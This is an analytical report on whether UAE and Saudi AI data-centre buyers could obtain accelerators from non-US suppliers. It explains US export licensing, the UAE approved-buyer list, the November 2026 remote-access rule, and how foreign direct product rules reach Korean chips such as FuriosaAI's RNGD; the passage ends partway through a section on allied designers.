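# Can Gulf AI buyers get chips from non-US suppliers, and what does that do to US export controls?

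## Who buys AI chips in the Gulf and what they need them for

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building some of the largest AI data centres outside the United States, and the chips they have announced for them come almost entirely from American designers. Since 2023 the US government has required a licence to ship the most powerful of these chips to the Gulf, and it has granted approval in exchange for security conditions and political alignment. The UAE has been nearly exempt from the licence requirement since July 2026, but Saudi Arabia still needs permission. How much a buyer will concede for US approval depends on what chips it could get without it. A refusal would be a nuisance if Huawei, the Chinese maker of the main alternative, could deliver something nearly as good on the same date, but it would leave a very expensive data centre without chips if no supplier could.

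### What an accelerator does

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the multiplications and additions that make up nearly all of an AI model's workload. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, calls its accelerators GPUs because they descend from graphics chips. A large language model is in practice a very long list of numbers called parameters. Using the model means turning text into numbers and repeatedly multiplying them by the parameters.

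Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text while software slightly adjusts its parameters after every batch, searching for good values. A training run of 10^25 operations is smaller than the runs behind today's leading models. At full rated speed, one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that the industry still uses as its yardstick, would need about 320 years to complete it, and ten thousand H100s would need twelve days. In practice, the ten thousand chips would take longer because they have to exchange results after every step and spend part of their time waiting for one another. This is why the wiring matters so much, and why ten thousand chips in one hall are more useful to a model developer than the same number spread over fifty sites.

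Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or do work. A single request takes little computing, but requests keep coming, and the model has to fit in memory first. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, the memory of 25 H100s, before it handles any requests. Manufacturers therefore sell rack-scale systems, which are cabinets of dozens of accelerators connected by wiring fast enough for software to treat them as one machine. The server maker HPE (2026) offers one with 72 of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs for models with more than a trillion parameters.

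### How to compare two chips

US export law ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, gives the formula in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The 2 reflects the industry's practice of counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. The bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number, so operations on more precise numbers count for more.

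Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut that skips half the multiplications when enough of the parameters are zero. Without sparsity the rate is 989 trillion, the figure given in Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*. Multiplying 989 by 16 bits gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. (The 8-bit calculation gives the same result, because the chip runs twice as fast but the multiplier is half as big.) The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for a chip with high enough performance for its area. The H100's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold, and Nvidia has since released two newer generations.

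TPP leaves out several things that buyers care about, including memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor. The chip reads this memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read all of it about 42 times a second. A language model generates one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters for each one. A model that fills the memory and uses all its parameters for every token therefore cannot generate more than about 42 tokens a second for one user, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Operators partly offset this limit by serving many users in one pass, but bandwidth often matters more than TPP for inference.

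The links between chips are another omission. Nvidia's link, NVLink, moves 900 gigabytes per second between H100s. That is about a quarter as fast as the chip's memory and seven times as fast as PCIe, the ordinary connection inside a server.

Performance per watt also matters, because data centres are planned in megawatts. A site with a fixed grid connection gets half the computing if it fills up with chips that are half as efficient. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, which works out at 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility draws 20 to 50% more power than its computing equipment alone, mostly because of cooling. It compares a site of just under 50 megawatts to Albany, New York, and one of over 1,000 megawatts to San Diego.

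### Who makes a chip

Nvidia designs its chips but depends on other companies to manufacture, assemble, package and test them, which it lists as a risk in its announcement of a deal with the Saudi company Humain (NVIDIA, 2025). A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry for the H100 is TSMC of Taiwan, whose process puts 80 billion transistors on each chip, according to PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Memory companies, the largest of them South Korean, supply the HBM. A packaging firm then mounts the processor and memory together as one part and tests it.

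The BIS rule calls the foundry a "front-end fabricator" and the packaging firm an "OSAT", for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test. Both must presume that an advanced chip falls under the strictest controls unless an approved designer vouches for its performance or its transistor count is low enough. Anyone hoping to replace Nvidia in the Gulf needs a design, a foundry, a source of HBM and a packager, all at once and in volume.

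### The buyers and their plans

The main buyer in the UAE is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. According to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, it is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and brother of its president. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, names the sovereign fund Mubadala as a backer. Two G42 subsidiaries, Core42 and Khazna, rent out computing power and build data centres, respectively. MGX, an investment company that Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024, invests in AI firms and infrastructure. Smaller buyers include Aleria, also of Abu Dhabi. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) puts its deployment at 16,000 chips.

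G42's largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with room for 5 gigawatts of data centres. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes its computing power as reserved for US hyperscalers (giant cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. The campus's first cluster, Stargate UAE, has a capacity of 1 gigawatt. G42 builds it, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025).

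Stargate UAE's first phase is slightly behind schedule. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported a promise that the first 200 megawatts would be ready by that quarter. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November 2026, still listed no operating capacity and projected the 200 megawatts for December, though its latest satellite image was a year old. Epoch AI expects that phase to hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, and the full gigawatt to hold the equivalent of about 2 million in early 2028. That is eight times the computing for five times the power, presumably because the later buildings will hold newer chips.

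Humain is the Saudi counterpart. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, set it up in May 2025. Hancock reports that Humain is targeting 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. The 2030 target is about four times the capacity of all Saudi data centres in early 2026, which was 467 megawatts.

Humain's chip orders are hard to add up because the announcements overlap. In May 2025 it planned to install up to 500 megawatts of Nvidia machines over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Six months later, HUMAIN (2025) described plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs within three years, some of them in the United States. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that Elon Musk announced the xAI site the same day. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*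 says the site's first cluster will have about 18,000 GB300s, which may well be the ones in Humain's May plan. Fortune (2025) also reports a $10 billion deal for 500 megawatts of AMD chips, 200 megawatts from Qualcomm and a partnership with the start-up Groq. All three are American companies, so spreading orders among them gives Humain some bargaining power over price but doesn't help it negotiate a US licence.

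Humain's most recent plan, for up to 84 megawatts, is much smaller and easier to believe. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported in October 2026 that 50 megawatts of the new capacity would go to an unnamed US customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) lists about 6,000 Blackwell-generation GPUs on 14 megawatts, starting in late 2026, and about 21,000 Rubin GPUs on 70 megawatts in mid-2027. The Rubin part still awaits final agreements. Together, these GPUs amount to less than 5% of the 600,000.

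The purchases Washington had approved by the end of 2025 were also modest. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a November 2025 authorisation for G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, and estimates that a gigawatt powers roughly 500,000 chips. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts. But the ratio changes with each chip generation. Humain's Blackwell phase works out at 2.3 kilowatts per GPU and its Rubin phase at 3.3, so a chip count is hard to interpret without knowing the chip model.

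Meanwhile, MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that construction has begun on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the construction contract for a second 100-megawatt site at about $1 billion.

Some of this computing is for domestic use. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses Humain's machines for inspections and fraud detection, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud*, and Humain says the cluster is over 90% busy. Humain is also training an Arabic chatbot. But the large quantities of computing are for export. In EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a future export business. The biggest customers so far are American: OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, xAI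 and the unnamed tenant in Saudi Arabia.

### What the Gulf brings

The usual explanation for building AI data centres in the Gulf is that it has land, cheap energy and capital. The Abu Dhabi campus covers ten square miles. The Commerce Department says nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, close enough for data centres there to respond quickly.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a large AI data centre, so cheap power saves Gulf buyers relatively little. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion for 1 gigawatt, or about $7.6 billion a year over five years. Running a gigawatt continuously at, say, five cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $440 million a year. *AI and Energy*, a KAPSARC study by Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, similarly finds that the cost of a Saudi data centre depends most on how heavily the hardware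 is used and how efficient it is, and only moderately on the electricity tariff. The availability of power is a bigger draw than its price, but providing it takes money and time. Humain signed for $667 million in loans in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) counts $293 million of that for GPUs to fill 25 megawatts and $373 million for grid connections that could one day serve a gigawatt.

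Money is now a constraint too. At the price per gigawatt that Epoch AI gives for Stargate UAE, Humain's 1.9 gigawatts would cost around $72 billion. An adviser told Hancock that the Public Investment Fund is explicit that its companies must rely less on state money. Humain is preparing to list its shares by 2029. G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to US companies, which would raise money and might also secure its access to chips. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates told Hancock that both companies want to stay in the American AI ecosystem.

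Gulf buyers may want US chips, but the US government partly decides whether they get them. If it refuses a licence or delays one for a year, how well G42 or Humain could cope depends on what else they can buy, how soon, and how much less computing they would get for the same money and electricity. A ministry could probably run its fraud-detection software on many kinds of chip, but a data-centre owner that leases to OpenAI can't install Huawei's machines unless OpenAI agrees to use them.

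## What US rules require of each Gulf buyer

The US government's power over G42 and Humain comes from the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS uses to control goods with both civilian and military uses. The rules that affect Gulf chip buyers have changed five times since 2023. As of December 2026, a seller needs a licence to ship an advanced AI chip to anyone in Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman. Shipping one to the UAE also requires a licence, unless everyone who will receive and use the chip is on an approved list.

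### How a licence works

The seller applies for permission to export. When Humain orders servers from an American manufacturer, the manufacturer applies to BIS and Humain waits for the decision. Permission is also required for re-exports from a third country, such as Taiwan, and for transfers between two companies inside Saudi Arabia. BIS estimates in its July 2026 rule on the UAE, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), that an application takes an average of 29.7 minutes to file.

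The application names the end users and the ultimate consignee, the party abroad that receives the goods. BIS normally shares it with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and they consider who will run the machines, who else could access them, and how likely the chips or their computing power are to end up in China. They can approve the sale, with or without conditions, or refuse it. The regulations call for a decision within 90 days, but the review can take much longer because several kinds of delay, such as waiting for more information from the applicant, don't count towards the limit. For a buyer with a finished building and no chips, a year without an answer is not very different from a refusal.

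The US can attach conditions to chip sales that affect how the buyer runs its business. Under a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026), Chinese orders must not take foundry capacity away from American customers, and shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what US customers receive. The Chinese buyer also has to screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips over a network. The rule doesn't apply to the Gulf, but customer screening is an obvious condition to impose on companies like G42 and Humain, which plan to rent out much of their computing power.

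BIS has also tried approving data centres in advance, so that they don't need a licence for every shipment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes this "validated end-user" scheme, which BIS opened to data centres in October 2024. Operators that met the standards for physical and computer security could receive chips under a general authorisation. According to an investor newsletter, Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), BIS abolished the data-centre scheme in November 2026. If so, Saudi operators have lost their only route to standing approval, while the UAE has a new one of its own.

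### How the Gulf came under the chip controls

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, targeted China, but a Chinese company could still buy through a subsidiary abroad or from a middleman in a third country. BIS tried to close this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. Sellers now needed a licence to ship controlled chips to any company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were going. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* lists this requirement among the measures against circumvention.

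The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to whole countries, which BIS chose using its existing lists. Country Group D:1 covers countries of national-security concern, D:4 those of missile-technology concern, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. All six Gulf monarchies were in D:4, which long predates the AI boom and mostly governs other goods. For example, an exporter couldn't use the licence exception for temporary exports to display a drone subject to missile-technology controls at a UAE trade show.

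A country in one of these groups is exempt from the chip licence requirement if it is also in A:5, the list of close partners, or A:6, another list of friendly countries. Israel is also in D:4, but it is exempt because it is in A:6. So from November 2023 Nvidia needed a licence to send an H100 to Riyadh or Abu Dhabi but not to Tel Aviv. No Gulf state was in A:5 or A:6 until BIS added the UAE to one of them in 2026.

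### The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a single global system. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies had nearly free access, and arms-embargoed countries had almost none. By Gayed's count, the middle tier held more than 120 countries, including the Gulf states, and each had a national ceiling on the computing power it could import.

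Gulf buyers already needed licences, so the main change for them was the national cap. Under the 2023 rule, an applicant with excellent security could in principle get approval for any quantity of chips. With a cap, G42 could do everything BIS asked and still find that other buyers in the UAE had used up the country's allowance. Gayed argues that the caps drove allied governments to negotiate with non-US suppliers. The threat to buy elsewhere is credible only to the extent that those suppliers could deliver, and in early 2025 no Gulf buyer had shown that it could fill a large data centre without American chips.

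On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule that set the caps. Companies would generally have had to comply from 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS kept enforcing the licence requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that weren't also in A:5 or A:6. Buyers in India or Malaysia could now import Nvidia's best chips without a US licence, but Gulf buyers still needed one, as they had in 2023. BIS also warned companies on 13 May about using Huawei's Ascend chips.

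The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the published regulations for another eighteen months, so they no longer matched the rules BIS applied. That left sellers unsure how much of the older system still applied. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau still needed licences wherever the chips were going. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* interprets the May 2025 announcement as already having had that effect. On that reading, a Chinese cloud company that wanted Nvidia chips for a data centre in Dubai would have needed a licence throughout.

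The clarification let "bona fide" data-centre operators that otherwise followed the rules keep using the chips they already had until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that BIS didn't define "bona fide".

### The deals of May 2025 and the six-month wait

On the day BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump was in Riyadh, starting a tour that also included Qatar and the UAE. Humain announced its Nvidia and AMD orders during the visit, and the Abu Dhabi campus was announced two days later. The US and UAE governments also agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. BIS later described the framework's aim as giving the UAE access to chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", meaning without leaving American data centres short of chips.

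Nvidia and the server makers still needed BIS to license each sale after these announcements, because the Gulf states remained in Country Group D:4. Humain and G42 waited six months, until November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised each of them to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

Commerce set the limit in computing power, measured in GB300s, so a buyer could take a larger number of older chips or fewer newer ones. The amounts were small compared with the buyers' plans, at about 6% of the 600,000 GPUs Humain was discussing that month and less than 2% of what G42's campus could hold.

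Approving a small first batch makes sense for a government that wants to keep its influence. Humain needs further approval to get more chips, and by then BIS will have records of how it handled the first 35,000. A single approval for all 600,000 would have given up most of that influence in advance. But approval in stages means Humain has to sign construction contracts, borrow money and find tenants for buildings years before it knows whether the chips for them can be exported.

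### The UAE's list of approved buyers

The UAE got much better terms in 2026. In a rule effective on 10 July, BIS removed the country from D:4 and D:3 (the equivalent list for chemical and biological weapons) and added it to A:5. Either the removal from D:4 or the addition to A:5 would normally have ended the country-wide licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement by making an exception for the UAE. Sales there still need a licence unless the ultimate consignee and all the end users are on a new list, Supplement No. 8. The same test applies to the class of chips just below the most powerful one.

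Under the UAE's upgraded export control status, chip access is "limited to approved entities", according to the full title of Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Much of the press missed this exception. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* disputes reports that advanced computing hardware had become licence-free for the country.

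The list allows UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, to receive advanced chips without a licence, but state-owned companies and government contractors can't rely on this. It also covers eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The only private Emirati companies on it are G42, including its cloud company, and Core42.

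Stargate UAE benefits because G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all on the list. Aleria and Anthropic, OpenAI's largest American rival, are not on it, so a seller needs a licence to ship chips to a UAE site for either of them. A seller also needs a licence to supply an Emirati bank or university, unless the buyer qualifies as a government agency. Nvidia doesn't need to be listed to sell, because the test applies only to those who receive and use the chips.

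G42's and Core42's places on the approved list will expire automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS says the two companies must "become U.S. companies" by then or reapply to stay approved, a condition few export licences have ever included. It doesn't define the phrase. Moving their legal headquarters to the US might be enough, or BIS might expect majority American ownership. G42's early talks about selling a majority stake to US companies make more sense given this deadline, which is four months away.

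A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS has another five days to notify the company. If they meet these deadlines, the process will be far quicker than the six months G42 waited in 2025. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, have no formal role, which gives the White House more influence over the decision.

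The investment company MGX falls between the two groups. It isn't on the list, so sellers need a licence to ship chips to it. But BIS said it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX to send semiconductors and servers to the UAE. This policy is stated in the rule's introduction but not in the regulations, so a later administration could drop it without amending them.

Being in A:5 also gives access to the Strategic Trade Authorization licence exception, which covers some military goods, satellites and other sensitive equipment. BIS limited this exception to approved companies too. The American companies can use it, for instance, to import thermal-imaging cameras for guarding their data centres. G42 and Core42 can't, because BIS approved them only for chips and related items. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* cautions that the practical benefit for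 some commercial companies may be smaller than the headlines suggested. BIS expects the whole change to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, though one application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

### Why the UAE and not its neighbours

BIS gave several reasons for the upgrade. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and the UAE had "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign in the 2026 war with Iran. The UAE is also the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and BIS values the country's investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. BIS also praised the UAE's export controls. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country, who works with local authorities to stop smugglers from using its ports and free zones.

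Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the region and Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet, yet both are still in D:4, so military partnership can't be the whole explanation. Good export controls are a more relevant reason, because the licence is meant to stop chips from reaching China. But if BIS were fully satisfied with the UAE's controls, it could have dropped the licence requirement for the whole country instead of choosing to trust particular companies, most of them American.

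The UAE's investment probably mattered a lot. BIS mentions AI first among the American industries that benefit from Emirati money, and the companies on the list include partners in the Abu Dhabi campus. Saudi Arabia also has a big sovereign fund and close military ties with Washington, but Humain is still applying for licences through its suppliers. If the Saudis want to copy the UAE, the July rule shows roughly what they would have to offer: investment in American industry, help in a war, American tenants in the data centres and perhaps American owners for the national AI company.

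### The November 2026 rule

The latest change came on 19 November 2026, with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The document calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's term. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the document. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. This outside authorship and the approval procedure for the UAE suggest that people above BIS now make many of the important decisions about chips.

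The new rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule instead restores the earlier licence requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. This made no practical difference for Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman, because BIS had never stopped enforcing the earlier requirement there.

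The rules for the UAE are a little less clear. In July, BIS still controlled the strongest chips there through the worldwide licence requirement, which it has now repealed. The restored requirement for D:4 countries doesn't cover the UAE, which has moved from D:4 to A:5. Taken alone, those two changes would let every UAE company buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. BIS almost certainly didn't intend that. It describes the November restrictions as "in addition to the current license requirements" and announces no relief for the UAE. In July it also named the UAE in the requirement for less powerful chips, and it would make no sense to control those but not the stronger ones. The July list presumably still determines who needs a licence.

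BIS also added five countries where it sees a high risk that chips will move on to China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt there, provided the sellers file reports. No such general exemption exists in the Gulf. Microsoft can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence because it is American, and in the UAE because it is on the list. In Saudi Arabia its suppliers have to apply. The same goes for the chips in xAI's planned Saudi data centre, even though xAI is both American and on the UAE list. (BIS tightened its checks on foundries and chip packagers in the same rule.)

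### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The biggest change in November concerns customers who use chips remotely. For years, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia chips could rent them in a foreign data centre and send its work over the internet, which didn't count as an export because the chips didn't move. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power this way wasn't subject to the export rules, and repeated that position in 2014.

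BIS has now closed much of this route by controlling the chips' intended use. A seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in a D:5 country or Macau. Subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent is based there. "Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking questions. BIS will consider applications case by case.

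Wiley and Morrison Foerster put the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s. That is a lot of computing for an ordinary business but very little for a developer of leading models. Running at full rated speed, 758 H100s would take about five months to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, which is small by today's standards. They equal about 0.3% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects in the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE.

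BIS applies the limit to the combined total across "linked data centres", so splitting the work between buildings doesn't avoid it. Linked data centres are sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them as one system. If Humain rented a Chinese developer 500 H100s in Riyadh and another 500 in a connected building on the Red Sea, the total would exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has also disallowed the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content, so building the chips into foreign-made equipment doesn't avoid the rules.

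The licence requirement can also arise after the chips have arrived. An operator might import Nvidia machines for a Saudi ministry, then decide two years later to rent them to a Chinese company. If that takes it over the threshold, the owner or operator needs a licence, even if it wasn't a party to the original sale. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which could prevent a growing data-centre company from buying more American chips.

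Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. A Chinese-owned video app could rent a large cluster in the Gulf to recommend videos to its users, but it couldn't train a chatbot of any size there without a licence. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two uses apart because both run on the same chips.

G42's approved status doesn't exempt it from the November control on rented computing. That control is in part 744 of the regulations, which contains the controls based on end use or end user, and BIS warned in July that the UAE list doesn't override these. So G42 can import chips without a licence until April, but not if it plans to rent more than the threshold amount of computing to Chinese companies. The same applies to OpenAI and Microsoft in Abu Dhabi. For companies that want to export AI services to half the world, the control rules out large contracts with most of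 China's AI industry unless BIS agrees.

The rule took effect at once, but parts of it may change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects of comment. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about past rentals "contestable". Operators that rented chips to Chinese customers before November could rely on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and they may dispute any suggestion that they broke the law.

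BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. Individual companies could face temporary export bans or be added to the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations that can't be supplied with some or all US-controlled goods without a licence. The UAE has the most to lose from a lower status, since it only left D:4 in July. Saudi Arabia is still in D:4, so its more serious risks are slower licences, trade penalties and action against Humain.

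### Who needs a licence now

The table shows the rules as of early December 2026 for chips in the strictest class, such as the H100 and everything Nvidia has released for large data centres since. "Licence" means the seller must obtain one before shipping. Two rules that apply in all six countries aren't repeated in the table. Sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau always need a licence. Sales to any data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP to such companies also need one, unless the exemption for recommendation systems applies.

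| Country | Government agencies | Local companies | US companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | No licence | Licence, except for G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027. BIS intends to favour applications involving MGX. | No licence for the eight listed companies and their subsidiaries; licence for the rest |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence. Humain won approval in November 2025 for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. | Licence |
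| Qatar | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Kuwait | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Bahrain | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Oman | Licence | Licence | Licence |

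## Why chips from Korea, Japan, Europe and Taiwan are not free of US control

A Saudi company that can't get a licence for Nvidia chips could try another American supplier, a designer in an allied country such as South Korea, or a Chinese company. The other American suppliers need the same licences as Nvidia. Allied designers also need them for almost any chip powerful enough for a large data centre, because the foundries that make their chips rely on American tools.

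### Nvidia's American rivals

TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in August that MI355X accelerators from AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor, were already serving Humain's customers in Saudi Arabia. AMD advertises about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the chip. That equals a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 40,000, two and a half times that of an H100.

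Cerebras, a Californian AI chip company, has even closer Gulf ties. G42 is an investor and provided 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024. That gives G42 some influence over Cerebras but not over BIS, which licenses chip exports.

The 4,800 TPP limit is now low enough to cover Groq's first chip, which GlobalFoundries makes on a 14-nanometre process that was already several generations old when Groq began installing the chips in Dammam. The chip performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 6,000. Groq is also less of a rival to Nvidia than it was, because Nvidia licensed its technology and hired its founder in December 2025. Qualcomm's data-centre chips are newer, but they are also American.

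### Following one chip from Seoul to Riyadh

FuriosaAI is a start-up in Seoul whose main product, RNGD, is an accelerator for inference. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan, and SK Hynix of South Korea supplies the high-bandwidth memory. If Humain ordered a thousand RNGD accelerators, the designer, foundry, memory maker and buyer would all be foreign, and the chips would never pass through the United States.

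BIS can still control the sale through a foreign direct product rule, which puts some foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction because of the technology, software or equipment used to make them. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes several such rules, each limited to particular combinations of goods, destinations, users and uses. The one for advanced chips dates from October 2022 and originally covered goods bound for China.

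A chip meets the rule's production test if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software. It also meets the test if the factory that makes it, or a major piece of equipment there, is such a product. RNGD almost certainly qualifies on both counts. Chip designers depend on software from the Californian companies Synopsys and Cadence, and TSMC's factories use many machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, but they use light sources developed in San Diego. Moving the order to Samsung wouldn't change this, because Samsung buys from the same toolmakers. BIS (2025) calls it "extremely challenging" to exceed its chip thresholds without US technology, software and tools.

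The next test is performance. RNGD's advertised 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second give a TPP of 4,096, below the 4,800 threshold. But a lower threshold of 1,600 applies to dense chips, to stop buyers from wiring together many small, efficient ones. BIS measures density by dividing TPP by the processor's area in square millimetres, and sets the limit at 5.92. FuriosaAI gives RNGD's area as 653 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.27, above the limit.

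4,096 ÷ 653 = 6.3

So RNGD falls just inside the strictest class. A version about 6% slower would drop into the weaker of the two classes that BIS created in 2023. Since 2024, a licence exception has generally let sellers ship chips in that class to countries like Saudi Arabia without applying for each sale. FuriosaAI could make a version for the Gulf fairly easily, if BIS accepted its figures and kept the exception in place.

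The last test is the destination. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the direct product rule for advanced chips to the whole world, and according to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept this reach when it repealed the rest of the rule in November 2026. An RNGD card is therefore under US jurisdiction even in a warehouse in Seoul. Jurisdiction alone doesn't create a licence requirement, so FuriosaAI can sell the card to a Japanese bank without a US licence. But the sale to Humain needs one, just as a shipment from Nvidia would, because Saudi Arabia is still in Country Group D:4.

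### Memory is controlled differently

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has its own control class, with a limit of 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of stack area. The RNGD chip has two stacks with a combined bandwidth of 1.5 terabytes per second, or 750 gigabytes per second each. Each stack covers roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives about 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, well over the limit. SK Hynix and Samsung also make their memory with American tools, which brings it under the direct product rule.

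BIS aimed this control at China. SK Hynix needs a licence to send loose HBM to China or to a company headquartered there, but it can generally ship HBM to Riyadh without one. Once a packager has mounted the memory beside a processor, BIS classifies the two together as an accelerator.

Humain can import loose HBM but has little use for it, because it has no processors to attach the memory to. Passing the HBM on to Huawei would need a licence wherever the handover took place. The memory control therefore affects the Gulf mainly by limiting what Chinese suppliers can build.

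### What allied designers sell

Rebellions, another South Korean start-up, has the best-known Gulf connection. The venture capital arm of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, invested $15 million in Rebellions in 2024, and the company opened a Saudi subsidiary the following year. It has designed one chip that Saudi Arabia can buy without a licence and another that would be much more useful to Humain.

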